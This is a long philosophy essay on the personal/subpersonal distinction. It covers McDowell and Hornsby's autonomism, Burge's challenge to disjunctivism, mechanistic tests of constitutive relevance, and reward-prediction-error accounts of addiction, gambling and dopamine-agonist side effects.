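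It is much less effective against other accounts on which mechanisms are constitutive. A whole often has a property that none of its parts has. No single letter in the word "bus" means anything, but the word consists of those letters in that order, used as English speakers use them. Similarly, someone could hold that seeing a speck consists partly in neural activity that has no meaning by itself, and partly in how that activity is connected with the frog's movements, surroundings and past. Such a person doesn't explain real content by pretended content, so McDowell's warning doesn't apply. (Colombo's reply to McDowell and Hornsby also defends a constitutive role for some mechanisms, on other grounds.)

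McDowell also argues from what experience is like. Dennett compared seeing the pages in front of him to having a presentiment that there are pages there, something a person finds herself inclined to suppose without being aware of the cause. McDowell objects that this leaves out our awareness of the object itself. A person who looks at a cat and thinks "That cat is asleep" is thinking about that very cat, not about whichever cat fits a description or caused her hunch. He makes a similar point about the detail at the edge of our vision, which we notice but don't report. Dennett located this detail in the memory store, whereas McDowell says it is in the part of the world we are looking at. These are good objections to Dennett's description of experience, but weaker ones to a theory of what experience consists in, since heat consists in the motion of molecules but doesn't feel like it. McDowell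 can reply that the comparison with heat fails because a theory of seeing has to preserve the fact that we see the cat itself. But a theorist who counts the cat as part of what seeing consists in, along with some neural activity, preserves that fact too.

### Hornsby's argument from Descartes

Hornsby applies McDowell's distinction to action. She thinks philosophers have misunderstood what was wrong with René Descartes's theory of how the soul moves the body. They usually blame the fact that Descartes's soul is not physical. She argues that a physical replacement for the soul would fail for the same reason, and her argument has seven steps:

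1. Descartes held that the soul moves the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain. The gland then drives "animal spirits" through the nerves and into the muscles.
2. When the woman at the bus stop raises her hand, her soul must will something. It can't be willing the gland to move, because a person can raise her hand without ever having heard of the gland. So it must be willing her hand to go up.
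3. A rational being can move one thing by moving another only if it knows how the one affects the other, as a driver knows that turning the wheel turns the car. The soul has no such knowledge about glands and hands.
4. The soul would therefore have to move the hand directly, from its place in the middle of the brain. This would be like psychokinesis, the supposed power to move distant objects by willing them to move.
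5. Many physicalists put a part of the brain where Descartes put the soul. They identify the woman's trying to raise her hand with an event in that part, and say that this event causes her hand to go up.
6. If the brain part moves the hand directly, it acts at a distance, just as the soul did. If it moves the hand indirectly, it needs to know how nerves affect hands, and parts of brains know nothing.
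7. So the trouble was not only that the soul is immaterial. Both theories leave out the one being that can raise the hand at will, the woman herself. *Mental causation*, the dependence of what people do on what they think and want, is visible only where a person is in view.

Hornsby draws two commitments from this. We must treat explanations of what persons do as genuine, and we must not expect facts about a person's parts to answer the questions those explanations answer. She thinks Descartes wanted to keep the first commitment but broke the second when he put the soul inside the head and had it push on a gland. In her view, many philosophers today break both. For example, they write that two beliefs produce a third instead of saying that somebody drew a conclusion. This leaves the person out of the description, and they then look inside her for the causes.

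Hornsby still leaves subpersonal psychology a great deal to explain. She thinks it is a perfectly good question what it is about our brains and nervous systems that lets us move our arms when we want to, recognise faces, understand speech, calculate, and feel pain or jealousy, and that only research can answer it. She even thinks her view gives researchers more freedom. Some philosophers argue that because people's thoughts are built from concepts in a systematic way, the brain must work with similarly structured symbols. This doesn't follow if facts about the brain don't have to match what we say about persons, so the brain may turn out to work more like a network of simple connected units.

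She accuses Dennett of abandoning both commitments once he began to explain what persons do by teams of subsystems and to take the intentional stance even towards thermostats. On his later view, "belief" has the same sense in every case. Hornsby replies that her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it believes no such thing, whereas a person really does have beliefs. If we lose this contrast, we lose our reason for giving persons a kind of explanation of their own. All that remains is the difference between a whole and its parts, which a cloud of gas and its molecules also have. (Drayson doubts that Dennett's original distinction carried the doctrine that Hornsby finds in it.)

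Dennett answers part of this by saying that the patterns we pick out from the intentional stance are really there, and that persons differ from simpler systems by degree. That difference can be very large, because a thermostat's few states justify only a few attributions, while a person's behaviour justifies thousands that fit together. But his remark that we need not take seriously whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs supports Hornsby's complaint, since on his view "belief" means the same when we apply it to people. McDowell's frog is also awkward for anyone who draws the line around persons alone, because a frog really finds things out but is not a person. Hornsby can allow for this because she treats the distinction between persons and their parts as a special case of one between animals and their parts.

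### Does a physicalist need a brain part that knows how to move a hand?

Hornsby expects physicalists to protest that they never attributed the powers of persons to parts of the brain, and they have a good case. Step 3 requires that whoever moves one thing by moving another know how the two are connected. This requirement applies to agents, who do one thing in order to do another, but not to causes in general. A spark can set off an explosion by way of a fuse without any knowledge being involved. On Davidson's view, the woman's trying to raise her hand is an event in her brain that causes her hand to rise by way of her nerves. The woman is still the one who tries, so no part of her brain needs to know how to do anything.

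The dilemma in step 6 therefore works only against someone who puts a small agent inside the head. Hornsby could say that it was meant only to show what the physicalist's story lacks. She writes that Descartes's difficulty comes from "the absence from it of anything by reference to which mental causation is intelligible". A list of neural events does not by itself show why raising a hand was sensible. But a description can omit something that is true of what it describes. A surveyor might record that a leather ball crossed a white line at 3.14 without mentioning football, and the event he recorded could still be the winning goal. To show that the woman's trying is not a neural event, Hornsby needs more than the fact that neural descriptions leave the woman out.

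Hornsby suggests that Ryle and Wittgenstein, if asked how the woman raises her hand, would have replied, "She just can." This is a correct and complete answer to someone who wants to know what else she does in order to raise it, as someone might open a door by turning a key, because she doesn't raise her hand by doing something else first. But it doesn't explain what makes her able to raise her hand when a stroke patient cannot, a question Hornsby would refer to neurologists.

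A philosopher may instead be asking how what the woman wants can make any difference to what her body does. Hornsby declines this question because she thinks it arises only for people whose theories have put an obstacle in the way. The obstacle here is the principle that every physical event has physical causes sufficient to produce it. If that is so, the signals in the woman's nerves were enough to make her hand go up, and it is hard to see what was left for her desire to do. But many people who have never read Descartes find this principle plausible. Hornsby can say that the woman's reasons explain why *she raised her hand* and not why *a hand went up*. But she could not have raised her hand without its going up, so the two facts must be connected somehow. Hornsby admits that resisting the usual view of causation would take more argument, and refers readers to the philosopher Helen Steward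 for it. Until someone supplies that argument, answering "she just can" sets the question aside without showing that it is confused.

McKay finds much of McDowell's picture of mind and world liberating, but he thinks the connection between reasons and physical causes needs explaining. He sees a tension between McDowell's common-sense view that reasons make things happen and the plausible view that physical causes leave no gaps for other causes to fill. He proposes that, in favourable circumstances, causal relations between a person's reasons and her actions are constituted by physical causal relations but not identical to them. The woman's decision to hail the bus would then still be the real explanation of her raised hand. But to get this result, McKay gives up the claim that physical processes only make action possible.

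### Burge, McDowell and the science of vision

The most direct scientific challenge to McDowell's separation of levels came in a dispute about perception. McDowell holds a form of *disjunctivism*, a family of theories on which genuine perceptions differ in kind, in some relevant respect, from illusions and hallucinations, even when the person can't tell them apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, Paul Snowdon, McDowell and M. G. F. Martin were among those who developed the approach from the early 1980s, and some of their versions differ significantly. In 2005 the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that disjunctivism contradicts the science of vision.

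Suppose that on Monday the woman sees a number 11 bus coming, and on Tuesday there is no bus, but an advertiser's screen sends exactly the same light to her eyes. Vision scientists explain how her visual system gets from patterns of light to an estimate of the size, shape and distance of the things around her. The system has only the light to work with, so if nothing else about it changes, it should reach the same estimate on both days. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, identifies this as the core of Burge's case. Burge thinks the science is committed to classing perceptions and misperceptions together when the same stimulation of the senses produces them. On his view, a philosopher who says that they differ in kind contradicts a successful science.

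McDowell replied in 2010, and again in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)* (2013), that his disjunctivism concerns what the two experiences allow the woman to know, and doesn't deny that they have something in common. On Monday the bus itself is present to her, which puts her in a position to know that a bus is coming, whereas on Tuesday it only seems to her that one is coming. Scientists can give the same account of how both experiences arose, even though only Monday's gave her knowledge. In the same way, a bank's machine may process a genuine note and a perfect forgery identically, though only the genuine note is money.

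Burge also argued that because our perceptual capacities are fallible, even a successful perception never gives a person a guarantee that things are as they seem. McDowell thinks Burge misunderstands what it is for a capacity to be fallible. A darts player who can hit the bullseye will sometimes miss, but her misses don't make her successful throws any less successful. Likewise, a person who can see what is in front of her will sometimes be fooled, but when she isn't, she sees it. This is a reasonable answer to the argument from fallibility. It doesn't help the woman find out whether today is Monday or Tuesday, so it won't satisfy people who think that knowledge requires being able to tell the difference. But that disagreement is about knowledge, and vision scientists can't settle it by studying how the eye responds to light.

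Burge also disputes McDowell's description of the brain, writing that he could see no sense in which the perceptual system is merely a syntactic engine. He accused McDowell of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody equates an animal's perceiving with the computations inside it. McDowell answers that Dennett came very close to doing so when he equated conscious perception with access to the results of such computations. McDowell adds that Burge uses "perceptual system" for states of the whole individual as well as processes inside her, while he uses it only for the processes.

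In 1994 McDowell said that talk of content inside the animal was irreducibly metaphorical. In 2013 he called that wording perhaps unduly provocative, preferring to say that scientists use words such as "compute" in an extended sense. In the primary sense, computing is something people learn to do with understanding. Scientists apply the word to the visual system because the comparison is illuminating, and they carry over only part of its meaning. This is more plausible than the earlier claim, but it weakens his 1994 argument. We speak of an electric "current" by extension from rivers, and electric currents are real. Likewise, if the visual system really carries information in an extended sense, a theory on which that information partly constitutes the animal's perception does not obviously make perception merely metaphorical.

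In 2011 Burge wrote that he objected mainly to McDowell's treating perceptual psychology as irrelevant. Other philosophers have since defended McDowell in different ways. Subotić (2023) reports that Goldhaber compares Burge's arguments with the literature in perceptual psychology, finds the arguments inadequate, and thinks Burge's hostility comes from assumptions about human rationality. *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization* concedes more to Burge. It accepts that scientists need a clear boundary between the mind and the world to explain how perception works, but treats the boundary as a simplification that gives them a well-defined object to study. Philosophers with other questions need not draw the boundary in the same place.

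McDowell has the better case on whether his view is compatible with the science, because he makes no claim about how experiences arise that a vision scientist would deny. That defence would not work for a disjunctivist who said that Monday's and Tuesday's experiences have no psychological state in common. But Burge is right to resist the idea that the science is irrelevant, and McDowell's own frog example helps to show why. Suppose researchers discovered that people's eyes pick up far less detail from a moving bus than people think, and that the woman had guessed the number from the colour and the time of day. McDowell's treatment of the frog suggests that we should then stop saying she saw the number. He could consistently add that the circuits the researchers studied are still no part of what it is to see a number.

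## The argument that some mechanisms are part of what an action is

Matteo Colombo thinks that, for some of the things people do, McDowell and Hornsby are wrong to treat every mechanism as a mere enabling condition. His paper *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction* argues that some subpersonal facts are constitutively relevant to some personal-level phenomena, and that explanations of those phenomena sometimes ought to use them. His doctoral thesis, *Complying with Norms* (2012), shares material with the paper and applies the same reasoning to how people follow social norms such as tipping or waiting in line.

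### Colombo: research at one level can correct concepts at another

Suppose the woman at the bus stop stands behind the last person there. We could explain her behaviour to someone who had never seen a queue by saying that she is waiting her turn. This describes what he has already seen, but with a concept that makes sense of it. Colombo thinks such redescription is central to how we ordinarily explain what people do.

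He combines this with an idea from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who argued that theories of the mind and theories of the brain should develop together. On this view we may have to revise the concepts we use at any level of explanation, and "the revisionary rationales may come from research at any level". We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. We explain what a person does by redescribing it with concepts that show what she is doing.
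2. Research at one level can give us good grounds for revising the concepts we use at another.
3. So research on mechanisms can give us good grounds for changing our description of what a person is doing.
4. A correct description of what she is doing tells us what her behaviour consists in.
5. So some facts about mechanisms are constitutively relevant to what persons do, and our explanations can, and sometimes should, draw on them.

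Colombo does not state step 4 separately, but Musholt (2013) supplies it when discussing his argument in *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures*. She writes that if neuroscience leads us to a new view of what an experience really is, it seems to have contributed to an account of what constitutes the experience, because Hornsby and McDowell themselves use "constitutive" for an account of what something consists in.

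Colombo expects corrections to our everyday psychology, and he thinks their extent will depend on which mechanisms researchers find. The argument does not imply that beliefs and desires are a myth. Paul Churchland went further, arguing that our everyday psychology is radically false and that neuroscience should replace it.

Colombo's account of social norms might correct the explanation that the woman queues because she thinks others expect it and wants to meet their expectations. He suggests that people often follow norms with very little thought. He cites ethnographic evidence that people who smoke cannabis cigars alone tend to put them out after a couple of puffs, as if someone were waiting for a turn. He proposes that such behaviour depends on brain systems that learn to predict social situations and rewards, and that social norms are devices for reducing uncertainty.

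The evidence about smokers is a reason to change the explanation, but it is evidence about what people do, so McDowell and Hornsby can use it too. The claim about uncertainty draws more on the study of mechanisms. But it might explain why societies have queues without explaining what the woman is doing when she stands in one.

### Shea: generalisations that link the levels

In *Neural Mechanisms of Decision-Making and the Personal Level*, Nicholas Shea asks whether neuroscience can tell us anything useful about making a voluntary choice. He considers two reasons to think it can't. One is the autonomist's objection that neural findings are about parts of people and so can't help us understand what people do. The other is *multiple realisation*, the idea that the same mental state can depend on different physical states in different individuals or species. If hunger is one kind of state in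 a human brain and quite another in an octopus, studying human brains may seem a poor way to find out what hunger is.

Shea argues that both objections would be weaker if researchers found empirical generalisations connecting subpersonal properties with personal-level phenomena. He offers three case studies as evidence that such generalisations exist.

Research on dopamine, which Colombo describes in his thesis, shows what such a generalisation might involve. Some dopamine neurons deep in the brain briefly change their firing when a reward is better or worse than expected. Their activity fits a quantity from computer science called the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. In a simple learning rule, the new expectation equals the old one plus some fraction of the error. Suppose the woman expects a trip on the number 11 bus to be worth 4 on some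 scale, it turns out to be worth 10, and the fraction is a half. The error is 6, so her expectation rises to 7. After another trip just as good, it rises to 8.5.

Suppose researchers found that the size of this neural signal reliably predicts how quickly people change their habits. They could explain why the woman switched to the number 11 after two good trips, while a neighbour who enjoyed the same trips just as much took a month. The two had much the same reasons for switching, so their reasons don't explain the difference. If the generalisation held for most people, their brains would also have to be alike in the relevant respect. Multiple realisation would then be no obstacle to studying human choice, even if octopuses make choices through different mechanisms.

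Davidson could accept all this, because the generalisation would have exceptions and so would not be a strict law. McDowell could accept it too, since an enabling condition can vary from person to person and affect what they do. A generalisation may hold because one thing is part of another, because one causes the other, or because both have a common cause. Musholt makes the related point that finding out which areas are active in a brain scan gives us only a correlation, and that to go further we need to know what the mechanism does and how.

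Shea also defends the way neuroscientists talk about representation. When they say that a neuron's firing depends on the "expected" reward, Shea sees no reason to think they are attributing consciousness to the neuron or holding it to standards of reasoning that apply only to persons. Similarly, a fuel gauge represents how much fuel is in the tank, and can do so wrongly, but nobody thinks the gauge is conscious or asks it to justify its reading. If neural representations are real in this modest sense, we have another reason to doubt McDowell's argument that perception can't consist in inner processing.

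### The mechanists' test

We can't distinguish a constituent from a cause using either Colombo's general argument or a linking generalisation. Craver's three conditions were meant to do this. Philosophers call them the *mutual manipulability* test because the part's activity and what the whole does must each change when researchers change the other. Krickel explains in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* that the full definition also requires both changes to result from "ideal interventions".

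Her main example is spatial memory, which researchers often study with the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform just below the surface, where a swimming mouse can't see it. After some practice, a healthy mouse swims almost straight to the platform. The whole mouse finds its way. The part is its hippocampus, a structure important for memory, which produces a map of the pool.

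In a *bottom-up* experiment, researchers interfere with the part and observe the whole. Rodents with a damaged hippocampus take much longer to find a hidden platform, but they still swim straight to one they can see, so the damage doesn't simply make them weak or blind. In a *top-down* experiment, researchers give the animal the task and record activity in the part. Cells in the hippocampus fire in patterns that depend on where the animal is. The hippocampus therefore seems to pass both halves of the test.

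The test is meant to exclude by-products. Brain scanners detect changes in blood flow when people perform a mental task, so these changes pass the top-down half of the test. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver denied that these changes belong to the mechanism, because a component must also pass the bottom-up half.

The mouse's heart is harder to exclude. If it stops, the mouse stops swimming, and swimming makes it beat faster, yet the heartbeat hardly seems to be part of remembering where the platform is. A mechanist could require a more specific effect, since changing the map sends the mouse to the wrong place, whereas slowing the heart only tires the mouse. The requirement is sensible, but to apply it we must already have decided that we are explaining how the mouse finds its way and not how it keeps swimming. We can't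 decide that by manipulating the parts, because it is a decision about how to describe what the whole animal is doing.

### Why nobody can intervene on the whole alone

The test's technical difficulty comes from the term "ideal intervention", which Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention on one thing to test its effect on another is ideal only if it has no other way of affecting the second. For example, a trial of a painkiller is spoiled if the doctor's friendly manner also relieves the pain.

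Krickel explains why this causes trouble for the top-down half of the test. Suppose the map-making in the hippocampus is a constituent of the mouse's navigating, and researchers do something that changes both. Either the change in navigating caused the change in map-making, or the reverse, or the researchers' action caused both changes. Most mechanists hold that constitution is not causation, which rules out the first two possibilities. So the researchers' action caused both changes, which an ideal intervention must not do. Philosophers call an intervention that does this *fat-handed*.

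Baumgartner and Casini point out that the consequences depend on how we read the test. If an activity must pass it to be a constituent, then nothing has any constituents, which is absurd. If passing is enough but not required, the test is useless because nothing ever passes it.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. In 2012 Bert Leuridan accepted that constitutive relevance is a special kind of causal relevance. Most mechanists reject this because they think a cause must be wholly distinct from its effect, and the activity of the hippocampus is part of what the mouse is doing. Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts it depends on. Researchers could then intervene on the mouse's navigation, but Krickel explains that this change makes constituents count as causes again.

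In 2020 Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel tried to use fat-handedness to identify constituents. They proposed that a part of a process is a constituent if a single intervention could change the part and the whole at the same time while directly changing at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler replies that this condition generally fails in biological systems with several components, and that scientists don't normally work by detecting the two changes simultaneously.

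Krickel's own solution is to divide the phenomenon into stages. The mouse's first strokes take it to a new place and so affect its hippocampus, and the activity there affects where it swims next. These are ordinary causal relations between separate events. The activity in the hippocampus can still be part of the whole swim rather than a cause of it.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich went further in 2021 and replaced the test. They describe a phenomenon by its input and its output, which for the mouse might be entering the pool and reaching the platform. A constituent is anything that lies causally between the two. To show that an activity in the hippocampus qualifies, researchers would need to find that:

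- blocking the activity after the mouse enters the pool changes or prevents its arrival;
- stimulating the activity produces the behaviour that leads to the platform;
- the activity occurs when the mouse does the task normally;
- the activity they block or stimulate is of the same kind, and in roughly the same range, as the activity that normally occurs.

These results are enough to show that something is a constituent, but some constituents can't meet all the conditions. For example, each of a person's kidneys helps to regulate the concentration of her blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates.

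Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes constitutive explanation just a kind of causal explanation. They also deny that changing the input changes the phenomenon. Tapping a worm's head makes it back up, but changing the *connection* between taps and backing up would require something like rewiring the worm. They prefer a theory they published in 2017, on which constitution is not a kind of causation. Kistler thinks the 2021 proposal leaves only chains of causes, with no levels. He wants scientists to build a separate causal model for each suspected component and then merge the models.

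The 2021 proposal does very little to help Colombo and Shea against McDowell and Hornsby, who have always accepted that neural events lie on the causal path between the sign on the bus and the woman's stepping aboard. If lying on that path is enough to make a neural event a constituent of the action, the same event can be both a constituent and an enabling condition.

### Two senses of "constitutive"

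Even if mechanists find a satisfactory test and the hippocampus passes it, it would not follow that the hippocampus is part of what finding one's way is. Circuits are constitutively relevant to adding in an electronic calculator, as gears are in an old mechanical one. But neither is part of what adding is, and a child can learn what adding is without hearing of either. On Krickel's account, the mechanists' notion should allow different types of mechanism to constitute the same type of phenomenon.

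McDowell and Hornsby can therefore accept that an action has many constituents in the mechanists' sense, which are parts of how a particular system does something. They deny only that these constituents are part of what it is for any creature to do it.

Colombo needs McDowell's sense, because he wants to show that McDowell and Hornsby are wrong. He confirms this by writing that subpersonal facts can be "constitutively (or conceptually) relevant". But his general argument doesn't establish relevance in that sense. The step from 3 to 5 assumes that if a fact gives us reason to revise our account of what something is, the fact is part of what that thing is. This is not generally true. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 partly because they had discovered Eris, a distant body slightly heavier than Pluto, but Eris is not part of what it is to be a planet. McDowell likewise treated the facts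 about the frog's eye as a reason to revise his account, not as part of what the frog's perceiving is.

So Colombo has a good argument against immunity to revision, but not yet one against constitutive independence. To get the stronger conclusion, he has to show that the revised concept is partly a concept of a mechanism. This happens in other sciences. Being water consists in being H₂O, although people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that. Colombo thinks addiction may be a similar case, and whether he is right depends on the clinical evidence. The idea is implausible for waiting one's turn. A visitor with a completely different kind of brain would be waiting her turn if she stood behind the last person at the bus stop, understood what queues were for and meant to board when her turn came.

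Shea's argument relies on both senses. Musholt quotes Shea on patients who hear voices. Shea supposes that the cause is a fault in the mechanisms that "constitute the normal capacity for responding to evidence in rational ways". Shea says this fault is part of the "constitutive basis" of the patient's experience, not just an external cause, and that it changes the nature of the experience. The first claim uses something like the mechanists' sense, and it is plausible if the theory of the fault is correct. The second is closer to McDowell's sense and needs further support. When a chip in a calculator fails, the machine starts to give wrong answers, but we can tell they are wrong only because what adding is has not changed. An autonomist can say the same about responding to evidence, since we count the patient's response as a failure by a standard of good reasoning that makes no reference to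 neurons.

Even so, Shea has identified a weakness in McDowell's classification. The air in a room and the working parts of a person's brain both make her reasoning possible, so McDowell has to call both enabling conditions. But the capacity to reason is located in the brain, and damage to the brain damages her ability to reason in a way that a shortage of air does not. McDowell could accept this and distinguish two kinds of enabling condition, but he would then need to explain why the internal kind is still not part of what the ability is.

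The autonomist can also point out that important differences between mechanisms need not matter at the personal level. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* gives the example of face recognition. Many researchers believe that the brain has a special module for recognising faces, though neither our experience nor our ordinary concepts distinguish this from other kinds of perception. If we learned that there was such a module, we could still correctly say that the woman *saw* both the driver's face and the number on the bus.

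The reverse can happen too. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, discusses an example from Jerome Wakefield about goslings, which become attached to the first moving thing they see after hatching. This is usually their mother, but Wakefield imagines a gosling that sees a fox, follows it and dies. He argues that its neurons stored the image as they should have, and that the problem was that the image was of a fox. Harriet Fagerberg rejects this separation between mind and brain. On her view, natural selection shaped the gosling's brain to form an attachment to its mother, so a brain that fails to do this is dysfunctional. Whichever of them is right about the word "dysfunction", a scientist who examined only the stored image and the neurons, without finding out what the gosling had seen, would not discover the mistake. This is a good reason to deny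 that the mechanism is *all* there is to what the gosling has done, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is no part of it.

Remembering is a better case for Colombo and Shea than queuing. Suppose the woman learned the route of the number 11 last year, lost all trace of it in an accident, and then heard it again from a stranger this morning. She now knows the route, but she doesn't *remember* it from last year. To remember it, she must know it now because of something she has kept since she learned it. So what happens inside her between learning and recall seems to be part of what remembering is, in McDowell's own sense. An autonomist can reply that people understood this long before brain science existed, and that the woman, not her hippocampus, keeps the knowledge. Colombo and Shea would then have to show that a person can keep something in this way only if some state of her parts preserves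 it. Even if they succeeded, that state need not be neural, so using a hippocampus would still be only the human way of remembering.

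## Addiction, gambling and hearing voices as test cases

In *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction*, Colombo needs a personal-level concept that research on mechanisms can revise, and he chose addiction. He uses research on how brains learn from rewards to work out which behaviours are addictions. People already explain addictive behaviour by both reasons and mechanisms. *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes addiction as straddling what Sellars called the scientific image, the world as our best sciences present it, and the manifest image, the framework in which persons and their reasons are central.

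### How a drug could keep raising its own value

The research concerns the reward prediction error that some dopamine neurons appear to signal. Its full version counts not only the reward obtained but also news about rewards that are still to come:

error = reward received + (discount × value now expected) − value expected before

The discount is a number below 1, because a later reward counts for less than an immediate one. Suppose it is 0.9, and the woman at the bus stop puts the value of waiting there at 5. She sees the number 11 bus coming, and she has learned from past trips that a ride on it is worth 10. She has received nothing yet, but the error is already 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. If she adds half of each error to her estimate, the value of waiting rises to 7. The error is 2 the next time the bus comes and 1 the time after that. As the value of waiting approaches 9, the bus surprises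 her less.

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish asked what would happen if a drug added to this signal directly. Cocaine raises dopamine levels by its chemical action, whether or not the user expected to enjoy it. Suppose a dose gives pleasure worth 10, adds 4 to the error, and has no other consequences. If expectations could cancel the added 4, the value of taking the drug would climb to 14 and stop. Redish assumed they can't, so the error never falls below 4. If a user initially values the drug at 0 and raises that value by half of each error, it will reach 7 after one dose, 10.5 after two, 12.5 after three and 14.5 after four. Each later dose will add another 2, without limit.

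Zack, St George and Clark (2020) describe the result as a perpetual escalation of *incentive salience*, the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, has on someone. This pull differs from pleasure. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats given a dopamine-boosting drug work harder for sugar without showing more signs of enjoying it. Someone could therefore increasingly want cocaine without liking it any better.

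Experiments have counted against the assumption that expectations can't cancel the drug's effect. A learner who already expects a reward gets no prediction error from it, and so learns little about a new signal that arrives alongside the old one. If cocaine produced an error every time, animals should keep learning about such signals. When Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, their rats learned little about the new signal, as they would have with food. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* objects more broadly that a distorted prediction error can't be all there is to addiction, because cocaine changes some parts of the brain without acting through the main dopamine receptor in these models. Redish's model is still a useful account of one way learning could go wrong, but it is not a good enough theory of addiction to serve as a definition.

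### Gambling, sex and the boundaries of addiction

Gamblers take no drug, so something else must disturb the signal if the same account is to apply to them. *Computational models of behavioral addictions* (2023), a review, treats it as an open question how behaviours like gambling come to resemble drug addiction so closely. The usual suggestion is that gambling always remains unpredictable. Suppose a slot machine pays 10 on one spin in four, at random. A gambler who has learned the odds expects 2.5 from each spin. A win gives an error of 7.5 and a loss gives an error of −2.5, so every spin produces an error, however long she plays.

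But this isn't enough to make playing more and more attractive, because on average three losses cancel one win and the value of a spin stays at 2.5. If her brain registered bad surprises only half as strongly as good ones, she would overrate the machine, but the value would still stop rising at 4. It would keep rising only if the uncertainty itself added something to the signal, as the drug does in Redish's model.

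Zack and colleagues propose that uncertainty about reward is the core feature that makes gambling addictive, and that the response of dopamine neurons to uncertainty may let the pull of gambling escalate. Some animal evidence supports this. In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues found that monkeys' dopamine neurons fired more and more while the animals waited for an uncertain juice reward, and most when the chance of getting it was even.

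Colombo concludes that if a behaviour is addictive because it keeps driving this learning system, then someone who can't stop gambling may be addicted in the same sense as a cocaine user. He thinks that so-called sex addiction is not addiction. If he is right, research on mechanisms would show which of two similar-looking patterns of behaviour falls under a concept we apply to whole persons.

Both verdicts now match the two main diagnostic manuals. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the addictions category of its manual, DSM-5, and rejected a proposed "hypersexual disorder". Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, calls the reclassification of gambling an important step and says that gambling's similarities to drug addiction were well documented. He adds that gambling probably doesn't damage the brain as drugs can, so studying gamblers may help to separate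 the causes of addiction from its effects. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, in effect since 2022, lists gambling under "disorders due to addictive behaviours" but classifies compulsive sexual behaviour disorder as an impulse control disorder.

Brain imaging studies since Colombo wrote have made his second verdict less secure. In 2014 Valerie Voon and colleagues showed sexually explicit videos to 19 men with compulsive sexual behaviour and 19 without. The first group had stronger responses in several regions that also respond to drug cues in drug users, including the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. These men reported more desire than the others, but not more liking. In 2017 Mateusz Gola and colleagues scanned 28 men seeking treatment for pornography use and 24 who were not. The men seeking treatment had a stronger response in the ventral striatum to a signal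 that an erotic picture was coming, but not to the picture itself or to a signal that they might win money.

Both studies fit the idea that wanting and liking have become separated, as researchers report in drug addiction. They don't show that the value of sex keeps rising in these men, and neither can establish whether the brain difference came before or after the behaviour. But anyone who holds that compulsive sexual behaviour leaves the reward system working normally now has to explain why these findings don't count against that view.

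In 2018 Shane Kraus and colleagues explained that the ICD-11 classification was deliberately cautious, because nobody yet knew whether the processes behind the condition were equivalent to those in drug and gambling disorders. So psychiatrists treat facts about mechanisms as grounds for reclassifying a condition, which is good evidence that the category of addiction is not immune to revision. However, findings about the prediction error have so far only suggested where the boundary of addiction might lie. The reclassification of gambling also did not change the explanation of any particular bet. A man who puts his wages on a horse still does so because he wants to win and thinks the horse has a chance.

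### When a medicine creates the desire

Correlations from brain scans don't show what causes what, but some patients take drugs that act directly on the dopamine system. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and gradually have more trouble moving. Doctors often give them *dopamine agonists*, which stimulate dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. Soon after these drugs came into wide use, doctors began to report patients who had taken up gambling, shopping or sex in ways that were out of character.

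Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest early study of these changes in 2010. They assessed 3,090 patients under treatment for Parkinson's disease at 46 centres in the United States and Canada, and looked for four problems:

| Problem | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |
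| At least one of the four | 13.6% |

Of the patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. The researchers assessed each patient once and did not assign the drugs at random, so the comparison can't by itself prove that the drugs caused the problems. For example, patients on agonists tend to be younger, and younger patients have more of these problems anyway. The difference remained, though, when the researchers allowed for such factors. A causal link is also very likely because the problems often begin after a patient starts the drug or takes more of it, and often fade when a doctor lowers the dose.

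The results also make it harder to draw a sharp division between gambling and sex, since the same drugs are associated with both. But an agonist may act on several processes at once, and more than 80% of patients who took one had none of the four problems. So the study supports a role for the dopamine system in general, but not the particular mechanism Redish described.

Imagine a retired accountant who has never cared for gambling but starts spending her afternoons at slot machines a few months after her doctor raises the dose of a drug she takes. She went to the arcade today because she wanted to play. She may have no reason for suddenly wanting to play, or may give one she has made up, and the drug explains why she has the desire.

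McDowell and Hornsby can accept all of this. Desires often have causes that are not reasons. Salty food makes people thirsty, and nobody thinks this chemistry replaces the explanation that someone drank because she was thirsty. They could say that the agonist explains why the accountant has the desire, and that the desire explains what she does.

This reply preserves the explanation of a single visit to the arcade, but the accountant's family wants to understand the whole change in her. Before they hear about the drug, they may suppose that she is bored or lonely, or that she hopes to win enough to pay off secret debts. Each of these would be a reasons explanation, and each would give them something to talk to her about. Once they know about the drug, they have grounds to drop these explanations, and they should call her doctor. The mechanism has changed both the treatment and the account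 of her reasons, but the family didn't need to know how dopamine receptors work. The timing of the dose would have been enough to make them suspicious, even if nobody understood the drug.

### Why incentives still matter

If the value of a drug grew without limit, it would eventually outweigh everything else. Stories about addiction often suggest that this happens. William James repeated one about an alcoholic who chopped off his own hand with an axe so that someone would give him brandy. Holton and Berridge (2014) find this story very hard to believe.

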